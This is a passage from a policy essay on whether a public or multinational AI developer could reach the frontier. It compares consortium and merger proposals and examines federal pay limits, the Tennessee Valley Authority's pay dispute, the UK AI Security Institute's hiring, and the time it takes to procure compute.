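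Governments that had spent $500 billion might also interfere with the founders. Leicht expects members to try to leave and voters to turn against AI as it threatens jobs, so he budgets $80 billion for political support, more than for staff, and calls it "a package of bribes". He says little about safety duties. The czars would tell the company when it ran into a policy its members would not give up, so the project's speed would depend on how many such policies there were.

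Leicht says his essay can be read as a plan or as a demonstration that no government would ever carry it out. His own conclusion is that "in the real world, none of this will happen". The essay is therefore weak evidence that a public developer will reach the frontier, but it is a useful list of what getting there would require. Anyone who hopes to do it with much less needs to say which of his items they can do without.

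### Two coalitions that would start smaller

Ten months earlier, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a joint "Public AI Company". Each country would put forward one organisation, such as the private company Mistral or Japan's public laboratory RIKEN. Together, the members would train the basic models, share computing power and sell through a single service. Each would adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres. The consortium would begin with four laboratories, not twenty, so that it could decide quickly.

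They don't think the company should begin by training a $2 billion frontier model, because good open models already exist. It would first build demand for those and train competitive frontier models later. It would need the customers, since Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France in July 2025.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) aim for the frontier more directly. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, they argue that a partnership of "bridge powers" can feasibly produce frontier models. The group, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote the memo for an Oxford research centre. A few central sites would do most of the work, and their managers could act without putting each decision to a vote of the members. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive rights to use the models in return.

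The economic case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the memo, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Ten countries can share the cost of training a model, and each can use it as much as it needs.

| | Tan and colleagues, August 2025 | Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | Leicht, June 2026 |
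|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Consortium of existing national companies and laboratories | Partnership with a few central sites and independent managers | One new company that absorbs existing teams |
| Funding | State shareholdings, promises to buy, access to public data and computing | Contributions in money or in kind; a leading cluster forecast to cost about $21 billion in 2028 | About $500 billion over four years, mostly from treasuries |
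| Expected distance from the frontier | Starts with other developers' open models, competes at the frontier later | "At or near the frontier" | At the frontier after about two years, if things go well |

Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is 13 to 15 times the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project the leading cluster of AI chips will cost in 2028. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion that year. Both projections extend past growth from 2025 figures, which were $3 billion for the cluster and $480 million for the training run.

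Much of the gap between the estimates arises because they cover different things. The blueprint estimates the cost of one cluster and one training run, and notes that a leading laboratory may undertake several of each in a year. Leicht estimates the cost of a whole laboratory for four years, including its experiments and the AI agents that write its code. The blueprint's lower figures therefore support the claim that a coalition could train a frontier model once, but Abecassis and colleagues themselves say that keeping up with the frontier would probably require significantly more investment. The EU plans five large data centres with about 100,000 chips each, which together would hold a sixth of the number Leicht wants.

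They hope to make up some of the difference with better methods. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less than the American leaders and built models that the blueprint describes as "below but comparable to" the frontier. Both companies followed the leaders closely, so they are better evidence that the partnership could stay near the frontier than that it could stay at it. The partnership would also bet on new approaches, especially to reasoning and reliability. Leicht thinks that if a better approach exists, a laboratory with far more chips and researchers will probably find it first.

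The blueprint is more hopeful about staff. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left those countries for American laboratories, who might feel some tie to home but would not necessarily return. Abecassis and colleagues expect a commitment to responsible development to attract such people, so they see a safety duty as partly an advantage in hiring, whereas the sceptics see only the delay.

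Both proposals rely on the precedent of Airbus, which shows that several governments can build a company that catches up with American leaders. But an airliner stays on sale for decades, so a late entrant with a good aircraft has time to find buyers, whereas a language model can be out of date within months. Tan and colleagues concede that the aircraft industry of the 1960s differed from AI in important ways. Airbus also divides the work between countries, with wings from Britain and tails from Spain. Splitting a training run between sites is less efficient than keeping it at one. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when split.

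The blueprint and Leicht disagree most about the value of a partnership that falls short of the frontier. The blueprint, by Abecassis and colleagues, calls the investment "not all-or-nothing" because even then members would have trained engineers, good data and more computing power. Leicht thinks a near miss would be useless for the purpose. If Washington restricts access to the frontier, he argues, a fast follower can't see the work it is trying to copy and lacks the AI agents that speed up the leaders' research. If Washington doesn't, countries can buy American models instead.

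A third case falls between Leicht's two, with access usually open but sometimes cut off. A country with its own slightly older model could use that until access returned. The June cutoff was too mild to make such a model very useful, because users could go back to Anthropic's older models. But a longer order that also covered those models would make a follower quite valuable, at a cost of far less than $500 billion.

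### Bringing the rivals in

A public developer that can't outpace the private laboratories might absorb them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI laboratory, predicted this in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI's power to push the US government into starting some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

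Aschenbrenner thinks the government could set up a joint venture with the laboratories and the big cloud companies without owning the laboratories, and deal with it as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He wants the government involved because he thinks no start-up could keep its models safe from Chinese spies and no chief executive should command something so powerful, not because he has a high opinion of officials. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for the $6,000 he needed for early work on the atomic bomb, and that another physicist, Leo Szilard, believed the authorities had delayed the project by at least a year.

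Belfield's allied partnership would bring the rivals in more gradually. It would start with a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance, since other buyers would already have taken the current generation. If its first frontier model succeeded, it would buy new chips and train a new model every year or two. The remaining private and national projects would join only after that. Belfield would have chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership for a certain period, rather than ban outside laboratories from training frontier models. Other developers could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's.

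The United States may already have a legal basis for something similar. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and gives the president some control over the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A president who used it to reserve the necessary computing power for a government project would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere in the country, without nationalising any company. She warns that its feasibility is open to dispute, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts, and takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

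Chip control would take time to work, because the laboratories would keep the chips they had bought and could go on improving their methods. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made huge data centres less important.

Once the merger worked, the public developer would have no domestic rivals to lag behind. But it might still fall short of what those rivals would have built if they had stayed independent. Thierer's case for letting many firms try different ideas applies more strongly to a merged developer than to a public developer that competes with private firms. Belfield concedes that replacing perhaps four frontier projects with one could stifle different approaches, and that his partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market.

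He also says that protecting such a project from foreign spies might require staff to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, give investigators details of their finances and sex lives, and ask permission before going to a conference abroad. He expects this to severely damage hiring and to slow research.

Supporters reply that laboratories that stayed independent would need much the same protection against spies. If a private company's best model can be copied, the company's speed helps a foreign rival as much as its own country. Belfield thinks companies won't accept such strict security unless the government makes their competitors accept it too. A merged project could also stop its members duplicating one another's experiments and use all their chips for the same training run. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI laboratories, so we can only guess whether the savings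 would outweigh the loss of competition.

Belfield doubts that the United States will fully nationalise its AI companies. Buying them at their market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would start a long legal and political fight. The government has had little experience of large nationalisations for decades. Technology companies also made up about a third of the value of the main US share index when he was writing, so taking away their expected profits from AI could bring down the whole market. He therefore proposes a partnership from which the companies can profit.

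In June 2026, the government stopped the sale of a frontier model with one order, and secured promises about future models, without owning any of the company. This is another reason to expect something less than a merger, because a government that can already control what laboratories release has less need to combine them. Leicht expects more of this "soft nationalisation", with the state taking shares in the laboratories and tying them closely to its intelligence agencies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI may soon be able to do all intellectual work and that it will be essential to military competition, but rejects Aschenbrenner's conclusion that a government takeover must follow.

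Controls of this kind leave the laboratories competing with one another, however. Ending that competition is the main safety argument for merging them.

### The race that a merger leaves

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project with no domestic rivals could adopt one set of thresholds at which work must stop, without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. Private laboratories do worry about this. When she was writing, Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

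In her design, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and keeping it halted would take approval from increasingly senior people. A board of experts would also vote at fixed points, such as before training began and before anyone used the finished model for research. Work would stop unless the developers could show at each point that going ahead was safe. She doesn't expect them to manage this for much more advanced models, because the science is not good enough yet, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

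A merger at home does not slow developers abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that fear of a foreign rival could tempt the project to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Aschenbrenner imagines such a choice, in which safety tests on the next model give unclear results and its developers would like three more months, but according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead.

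Moonshot was also about three months behind the best publicly available model in early December, so a pause of that length could let it catch up. A secretive merged project might start with a longer lead, since followers could no longer learn from its models by using them.

Belfield wants to keep the partnership's lead large enough to allow time for careful testing, by continuing to deny China the best chips. America and its allies make nearly all of them. In 2024 he could describe these restrictions as deepening existing policy. By June 2026, according to Leicht, the administration was hesitating to restrict chip sales to China, partly because it feared that restrictions would push Chinese companies into making better chips of their own. Without restrictions, the partnership would have little spare time for safety.

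A merger could also make the foreign race worse. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner says he is only describing. Belfield shares some of this concern, and ranks a purely national project below private and allied ones for keeping the peace, because other states would fear a surprise attack. Aschenbrenner answers that the contest will come anyway, and that private laboratories would lose it by letting their models be stolen.

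Belfield thinks that allies would help here, even if they slowed the project somewhat. A government would find it hard to keep a planned surprise attack secret if several other governments and a group of companies had to know about it. The partnership could also show rivals some of its safety assessments, and might eventually let them inspect its data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national laboratory start work early on ways to check whether a country was secretly training advanced models. If that worked, the United States and China could agree to slow down together, and the merged project could pause without losing its lead.

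## Whether it could hire and keep researchers

A public developer has to persuade hundreds of people with very well-paid alternatives to work for it. This is true even if a government creates it by merging existing laboratories, because their researchers can leave. Lockwood considers this the biggest obstacle. How big it is depends on the developer's legal form, because the pay scales that critics usually have in mind bind government agencies and few other employers.

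### What a federal agency can pay

Most office staff of the US government are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. They also receive a locality payment, a percentage of salary that varies with local wages. By law, salary and locality payment together can't exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, from the Office of Personnel Management, lists that rate as $197,200.

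The pay ceiling is the same everywhere, so in expensive places the top steps of the scale have the same salary. In the Dallas area, the top grade starts at $160,836 and reaches the ceiling at the eighth step, so the last two steps bring no raise, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff salary table, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. Around San Francisco, where most of the people a public developer would want already live, most steps in the top grade are at the ceiling.

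Agencies can put senior scientists on a separate pay scale. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025) lists the scale's maximum as $228,000, or $209,600 at agencies whose appraisal systems OPM has not certified. Bonuses can't add much because the law also caps total annual pay at $253,100 for most staff and $292,300 for senior scientists under a certified system.

The main way to pay more is critical-position pay, which Congress created in 1990 for jobs that need extremely rare expertise. An agency may use it only as far as needed to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. According to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), 15 agencies had permission to fill 65 such positions in 2025 but reported paying only 25 people this way. OPM partly blamed the low use on its own regulations, which allowed the higher rates only in "exceptional" or "rare" circumstances without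 defining either term. It removed those conditions in August 2026. An agency with permission can now pay up to $253,100, and more if OPM's director approves in writing.

But the law still allows no more than 800 critical positions across the whole government, and in May 2026 President Trump set aside up to 400 of them for people working on national-security investments, with salaries of up to $400,000. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, explained in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) that agencies would use these positions to hire financiers, engineers and lawyers for deals in minerals, shipyards and semiconductors. Trump's administration is the first to seek rates above $253,100, so in the scheme's first 36 years nobody had tried to use it to compete with the best-paying employers.

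An agency can also reduce or end critical pay, and under the new rule the employee has no right to appeal. A researcher who gave up shares in Anthropic for a federal salary of $400,000 could be back on the ordinary pay scale after an annual review.

### Waiting for a start date

Federal hiring is slow as well. FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* reports that it took 101 days on average in fiscal 2023, four days longer than two years earlier. The Office of Personnel Management's goal for executive agencies is 80 days. The inspector general of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that hiring for GAO's most important jobs took about 103 days in 2024.

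A developer that worked on classified premises would also need security clearances for its staff. Top Secret cases now take 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that follows, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts high-risk investigations at 60 days, down from 157, but that figure leaves out the decision stage and counts only the fastest 90% of cases.

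The council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of the people whom agencies vet start work on a preliminary decision. A public developer could start newcomers on unclassified work in the same way, provided that it didn't classify the training runs they had come to work on. Recruits who had to wait 243 days for vetting would find that the problems had changed, because at the frontier's recent pace the time horizon of the best models grows nearly fivefold in that time.

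Citizenship could be a harder limit than time. The United States rarely gives clearances to non-citizens, and much of the talent at American AI laboratories comes from abroad. The June export controls on Claude Fable 5 denied access even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. A public developer permanently under similar rules would have to do without foreign staff, however much it paid.

### The private offer

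OpenAI pays research scientists base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 in 2026, before equity. The bottom of that range is well above the General Schedule's ceiling and close to the normal maximum for critical pay. A federal agency could therefore use critical pay to match OpenAI's lowest base salaries for research scientists, but only for a few people at a time.

In their *Nature* essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026), who also favour nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic, cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, or about 317 times the General Schedule's ceiling. No public body will pay that, but few researchers at private companies get it either, and a developer doesn't need to hire every researcher it wants.

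Typical total pay, including shares, matters more than base salary, but it is harder to know because it depends on what investors think the company is worth. Leicht's plan allows $3.3 million a year in cash for an ordinary member of the technical staff. If that is anywhere near right, base salary is the smaller part of the pay gap. Shares also discourage people from leaving, since employees who leave early usually lose the shares they have not yet earned.

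### Ways around the pay scale

Contractor-run laboratories avoid the General Schedule because their staff work for the contractor, but federal procurement law caps how much of each employee's yearly compensation the government will reimburse. Congress set the cap at $487,000 in 2013 and tied it to wage growth, which had raised it to about $670,000 by 2025. A contractor that pays more must cover the excess from its own fee.

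Los Alamos could therefore match nearly all of OpenAI's range of base salaries, but it could not offer shares. The law also lets the head of an agency make narrowly targeted exceptions for scientists, engineers and other experts whose skills the agency needs. Unlike the rules for critical-position pay, it doesn't limit how many people can receive these exceptions. An energy secretary could try to pay several hundred AI researchers $1 million each under existing law, although that many exceptions would be hard to describe as "narrowly targeted". Congress would still have to fund the laboratory every year.

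TVA, the government's electricity company, has even more freedom to set pay. Its founding act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2008), requires it to base its pay plan on an annual survey of what private companies, public utilities and governments pay for similar jobs, and to consider recruitment and retention. TVA's chief executive sets salaries up to level IV of the Executive Schedule. Its board approves anything higher, and the act sets no maximum. A charter with the same clause would let an AI developer survey pay at OpenAI and Google and base its own cash pay on the results.

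Secondments, in which people work for the government temporarily and then return to their employers, could avoid the federal pay limit without changing the pay scale. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, agencies can borrow people from universities, non-profits and other governments for two years, and then for two more. These people can stay on their home institution's payroll, so the federal scale doesn't limit their salaries. But the act doesn't cover ordinary companies, where most frontier researchers work.

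A newer government scheme, Tech Force, lets technologists take leave from a private employer, become full-time federal employees and keep their deferred compensation. Kupor reports that by June 2026 Tech Force had hired about 200 people across more than 20 agencies and had just made its first hire directly from a partner company.

Secondment would work less well for a developer competing with the companies that lend the staff. Google has little reason to lend a good researcher to a rival, and would probably want that person back with whatever they had learned. Federal ethics law also makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. A researcher with unvested OpenAI shares would have such an interest in much of what a public AI developer did. Secondments might fill gaps in evaluation, security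 or data-centre engineering, but they are a poor way to build a core research team that has to stay together for several models.

### What happened to TVA's exemption

A legal exemption helps only if politicians leave it alone, and TVA's has been seriously tested twice. The first time was in August 2020, when Trump, angry that TVA was outsourcing technology jobs and that its chief executive, Jeffrey Lyash, earned so much, fired the chairman of TVA's board and another member. Lyash was then the highest-paid federal employee, earning about $8 million a year. Trump said any successor should earn no more than $500,000 (CBS News, *Trump moves to overhaul Tennessee Valley Authority leadership*).

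TVA gave way on the outsourcing but not on pay. Lyash kept his job, and in February 2021, after Trump had left office, the board rejected Trump's criticism and voted to let Lyash earn more (Chattanooga Times Free Press, *TVA board rejects Trump criticism of TVA pay*). Pay studies showed that he still made far less than the average at comparable private utilities. His compensation passed $10.5 million in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

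The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) board had to hold out against Trump for less than six months before he left office, so its resistance was weak evidence that a market-pay clause in a charter is safe. In March 2026, after returning to office, he sent the board a memorandum, *Promoting Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices at the Tennessee Valley Authority* (White House, 2026). He compared TVA executives' pay with his own $400,000 and the roughly $254,000 earned by the highest-paid state governor. He asked the board to consider capping every TVA employee's total pay, including bonuses, at $500,000.

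Trump told the TVA board to give "greater weight" to government salaries in its annual survey, and to adopt the limit if the survey supported it. He could do this without Congress changing the act because the clause that had let TVA match the market also mentions government pay. A charter for an AI developer could prevent this by naming only private AI companies as the comparison for pay.

The limit meant a pay cut of more than 90% for Don Moul, who was chief executive by then, and he announced his resignation within weeks. *Why this TVA chief exec could be more challenging to replace* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the cap would cut the pay of more than 200 employees. It quotes a conservative consultant, Craig Shirley, who objected that TVA's competitors are "the biggest, most profitable utilities in the country". An AI developer's defenders would have to make the same argument about companies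 that pay far more than utilities do.

TVA hired its new chief, Mike Skaggs, out of retirement, and the board set his salary at $500,000. Dassow (2026), in *Retired TVA CEO Don Moul made $9.5M last year*, reports that Skaggs earned $317,000 in his first five months and was by far the lowest-paid of TVA's top executives. Moul's $9.5 million for the year included $2.5 million in severance. A salary like Skaggs's is easier to accept for a retired manager, who can afford to take the job as a public service, than for a 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage in San Francisco and an offer from Google.

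Some of the exemption remains. Dassow (2026) reports in *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B* that Skaggs can earn up to $499,000 more in performance pay, which would bring his total to almost double the limit Trump asked for. Other executives still earn more than he does, so the board has so far conceded most on the chief executive's pay, which the public watches. An AI developer might similarly pay its researchers more than its director.

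Earning its own money did not protect TVA. Almost all of its $14.2 billion in revenue came from selling electricity, yet Trump still described its salaries as a matter of "public resources". He also recommended the limit for all pay arrangements made after the memorandum. That spares most of the staff at an old utility for a while, but a similar rule would reach nearly everyone at a new AI developer, because they would be recent hires.

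TVA gave way because the president could appoint and remove its board. A company like Comsat, where shareholders choose most of the directors, would be much less exposed to such pressure, though a president could still threaten its licences or government contracts.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best current example of a government hiring frontier AI researchers. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make AI safe. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the leading laboratories.

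AISI pays researchers above civil-service rates by adding a large allowance to an ordinary salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement for researchers who want to study misbehaving AI agents, states that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the "technical allowance" is £70,395. The job is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level, which few technology companies would match.

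At around $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $190,000, slightly less than the General Schedule's ceiling. So a government body has built a respected technical team while paying most of its members no more than an American agency could. Salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and competes for the same people.

How AISI hires may matter as much as the money. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes a process for technical jobs similar to a start-up's, with a CV and a short statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsors visas. Not every role needs security vetting. The intermediate clearances usually require two years' recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten, so a developer that required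 the highest clearance for everyone would lose much of the advantage of recruiting abroad.

Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to join AISI and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls it his favourite job to date. He thinks that government friction there "has in many ways reduced over time", and that a team that uses its freedom to get results is given more of it. The blame argument implies the opposite, that officials will tighten control as the stakes rise. Irving was fond of AISI and was recruiting his own successor as he wrote, so he had reasons to be kind, but he was also leaving and could have complained with little risk to himself.

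He was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. His departure is not evidence that AISI loses people over pay. It does show how concentrated the field is in the Bay Area, and a public developer in London, Paris or Tennessee would keep losing people to the area for reasons that higher pay can't address.

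One departure is very weak evidence about retention. AISI's careers page also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director, but neither the page nor the job advertisement gives a turnover rate or leavers' destinations. If most people stayed three or four years, the sceptics' prediction that a public body loses researchers faster than it can replace them would look weak. If most left after eighteen months for Anthropic or OpenAI, AISI would look more like a training scheme. Leavers who joined developers of open-weight models would be a smaller loss, since a public developer could use whatever they published.

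Even excellent retention at AISI wouldn't show that a frontier developer could keep its researchers, because evaluating models is different work from building them. An evaluator needs dozens of good researchers, while Leicht's plan for a frontier developer includes more than 3,000 technical staff. A late or mediocre evaluation is still of some use, but there is little need for a mediocre frontier model. AISI also recruits by advertising access to several companies' models before release, which those companies would be unlikely to give to a public body that was training a competing model.

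The appeal of AISI's mission may not carry over to a public AGI developer either. People who take a pay cut to reduce the dangers of AI don't necessarily want to build more powerful AI, even for a government. Some would think a public developer with strict safety duties was the best place to work, while others would see it as another competitor in the race to build AGI.

### How much pay researchers will give up

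Some researchers accept less money for work they prefer. Sanders and Schneier cite studies which found that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. A 20% cut would reduce the bottom of OpenAI's base range from $245,000 to $196,000, which is just within the General Schedule. It would reduce a salary of $685,000 to $548,000, which is more than any federal pay scale allows. If the private package is worth $3.3 million, a researcher who joined an agency at the pay ceiling would be taking a 94% cut.

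So the freedom to publish is worth roughly the gap between a junior private salary and a senior federal one, but it does not come close to making up for lost equity. Researchers might accept a further pay cut for each of a strong mission, good colleagues and a lot of compute, but nobody has measured the combined effect. People who would accept 20% less for any one of these might not accept 60% less for all three.

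Letting researchers publish also conflicts with what some people want from a public developer. A fast follower that releases its weights can let its researchers publish nearly everything, which the leading laboratories mostly don't. A national project trying to stay ahead of China would have to forbid this. Belfield's windowless rooms and background checks would make the job less open than a private one, when openness is usually an advantage of public research, so the developer would have to pay more than the market rate rather than less.

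Data on who leaves universities for industry are discouraging, because the people most likely to go are young and already successful, and a new laboratory would most want to hire them. Sanders and Schneier describe a study of these moves based on nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The study compares two extremes, however, and people go to industry for chips and data as well as salaries, so a public developer with plenty of compute might have kept some of them.

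Sanders and Schneier, however, think the technology companies are wrong to bet on individual stars, because science is a team effort. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011, which found that larger collaborations consistently produced work with more impact, and the hundreds of people behind the first detection of gravitational waves. They argue that universities should pay junior researchers more, hold down pay at the top, and compete on the integrity of their mission.

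If Sanders and Schneier are right, a public developer could ignore the $250 million offers and hire many very good people on decent salaries. That is plausible for much of the work, since training a large model takes many careful engineers. But the citation studies don't show that the members of a successful team are interchangeable. Google DeepMind, one of the strong institutions Sanders and Schneier admire, pays commercial salaries. Their model of a public alternative is Apertus, a Swiss language model whose makers were not trying to compete at the frontier. Their argument suits a developer like that much better than one that has to lead.

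High pay alone isn't enough, as the quarrels inside Meta's laboratory suggest. Researchers also want to work with people they respect, on models that matter. If a public developer can attract a strong founding group, others will join them for less pay. Once it has fallen behind, though, it runs a serious risk of losing its best people, because they will be the first to get offers from more exciting developers.

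### The price of a thousand researchers

Suppose a public developer hired 1,000 researchers and engineers at whatever salaries it took. Leicht plans for more, but the number needed may fall if AI agents take over more of the work. The table compares the cost of these staff with the developer's spending on compute. Private laboratories don't publish budgets that separate research from serving customers, so the compute figure is Leicht's estimate for chips and data centres, about $72 billion a year.

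| Pay per person | Yearly cost of 1,000 people | Share of a $72 billion compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (General Schedule ceiling) | $197 million | 0.3% |
| $400,000 (highest critical pay approved so far) | $400 million | 0.6% |
| $685,000 (top of OpenAI's base range) | $685 million | 1% |
| $3.3 million (Leicht's average, with cash in place of shares) | $3.3 billion | 4.6% |

Paying the full market rate instead of the federal ceiling would cost an extra $3.1 billion a year, a little over 4% of the compute budget. If better-paid researchers got 5% more out of the same chips, the gain would be worth more than the extra salary cost. Ten star researchers on Meta's terms would add $625 million, less than 1% of the compute budget. These sums are smaller still relative to what the largest technology companies spend. Sanders and Schneier put the AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft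 and Meta at $650 billion for 2026, or about $160 billion each, although much of that goes on serving customers.

Pay rules, rather than money, are the obstacle for a developer on this scale. If a legislature voted $72 billion a year for chips, holding researchers to civil-service salaries would save little by comparison, because salaries are the cheapest part of the project. But a federal agency couldn't pay 1,000 researchers above the ordinary scales, because the law allows only 800 critical positions across the whole government and the president has promised up to half of them to dealmakers. Congress would have to amend the statute or write a new one.

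Whether a developer could compete for researchers on pay depends on its budget. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run of 2028 to cost $6.6 billion, and employing 1,000 people at $3.3 million each would add half that amount every year. A consortium that planned to adapt other developers' open models, with a compute budget of perhaps $1 billion, could pay such salaries to a few dozen people at most. It would have to attract researchers through its mission, the chance to publish and its location, as AISI does. That may be enough, since its researchers would not be expected to build the most capable models.

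Paying researchers $3.3 billion would be harder to defend politically than its share of even a rich developer's budget suggests. It is more than a third of what the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, spends in a year. It would go to 1,000 people, each earning about eight times as much as the president. TVA paid far fewer people far less on average, using its customers' money, and still lost the argument over its chief executive's pay. An exemption for AI researchers would probably pass most easily during a national scare about AI and be hardest to defend some years later, when the scare had faded and the developer needed to keep the people it had hired.

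## Whether it could buy enough computing power in time

A frontier developer spends far more on compute (chips and data centres) than on pay, and a public developer would need that compute quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If that growth continued, a government that ordered as much compute as OpenAI has today and waited two years for it would then have about a sixteenth as much as OpenAI.

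### From a budget request to a running machine

An American agency that wants a large computer first needs money from Congress. It starts drafting its request about 18 months before the fiscal year in which it hopes to spend the money. The president sends the budget to Congress in February, and the fiscal year begins on 1 October. Congress rarely finishes its spending bills by then, so it usually passes a stopgap law that continues last year's funding. Agencies normally can't start new projects under such a law.

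Discovery, a supercomputer for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, shows how long the later steps can take. Oak Ridge asked for bids in the summer of 2024, and in October 2025 the Department of Energy announced that AMD and HPE would build the machine. According to IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025), it should arrive in 2028 and be ready for use in 2029.

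| Step | Usual time | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | 10 months | The White House can cut or drop the request |
| Appropriation | 8 months | Stopgap laws often add several months |
| Tender and award | About 15 months for Discovery | Buying a standard product is quicker |
| Protest by a losing bidder | Up to 100 days | A lawsuit can take years |
| Environmental review of the site | Up to 1 year, or 2 for a full study | Can run alongside other steps |
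| Delivery | 2 to 3 years for Discovery | Chips already in production arrive sooner |
| Installation and testing | Up to a year | Weeks or months for a standard cluster |

The whole process takes about six years. An agency could save perhaps two years by writing the tender while Congress debates and preparing the site while the vendor makes the chips.

Protests by losing bidders are less likely to delay a purchase than people often think. If a bidder complains to the Government Accountability Office in time, work on the contract normally stops until the office decides, which it must do within 100 days. But the office doesn't usually hear complaints about purchases by contractor-run laboratories, so a developer modelled on Los Alamos or Oak Ridge would mostly avoid this delay. Lawsuits are a bigger risk. The Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion,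 in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

A corporation like TVA or Comsat, whose board approves its spending, would skip the first two steps.

Discovery is also a slow example because Oak Ridge wanted a new AMD chip suited to both scientific simulation and AI, and had to wait for AMD to make it. An AI developer could avoid that wait by buying chips already on sale, though they would be closer to obsolete. Delay would set the developer back in either case, because the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the leader would become almost a hundred times more powerful over the roughly five years from Discovery's tender to its first use.

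### What a private company does instead

xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and bought chips that were already in production. By March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips, worth an estimated $7 billion. xAI also ran gas turbines there before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines did not need one. A public developer would find that hard to defend to the legislature that paid for it.

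Most private sites take longer. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters gives a target of a year and a half for Microsoft and OpenAI's 700-megawatt site near Atlanta, and two and a half years for a 1.5-gigawatt site in Wisconsin. Microsoft paused some of the work in Wisconsin in January 2025. A fair comparison is therefore about two years for a very large private site and four to six for a federal one.

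Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies rather than building it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's newsletter article on frontier laboratories, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months in early 2025 to install new hardware and start earning money from it, but only weeks by late 2025.

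A public developer could also rent computing power instead of building data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so a public developer could try to outbid other users. But supply is tight, and rental prices have risen by about 30% this year. An agency would also need a tender and an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act generally bars American officials from committing money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so an agency could not easily sign a long lease that relied on future budgets.

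If a public developer orders as much compute as the leading private developer has that day, the order will be a smaller share of the leader's compute by the time it arrives. The next table shows that share. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the share after t years is 1/gᵗ.

| Time from order to use | Leader grows 4× a year | Leader grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 71% |
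| 1 year | 25% | 50% |
| 2 years | 6% | 25% |
| 40 months | 1% | 10% |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 3% |

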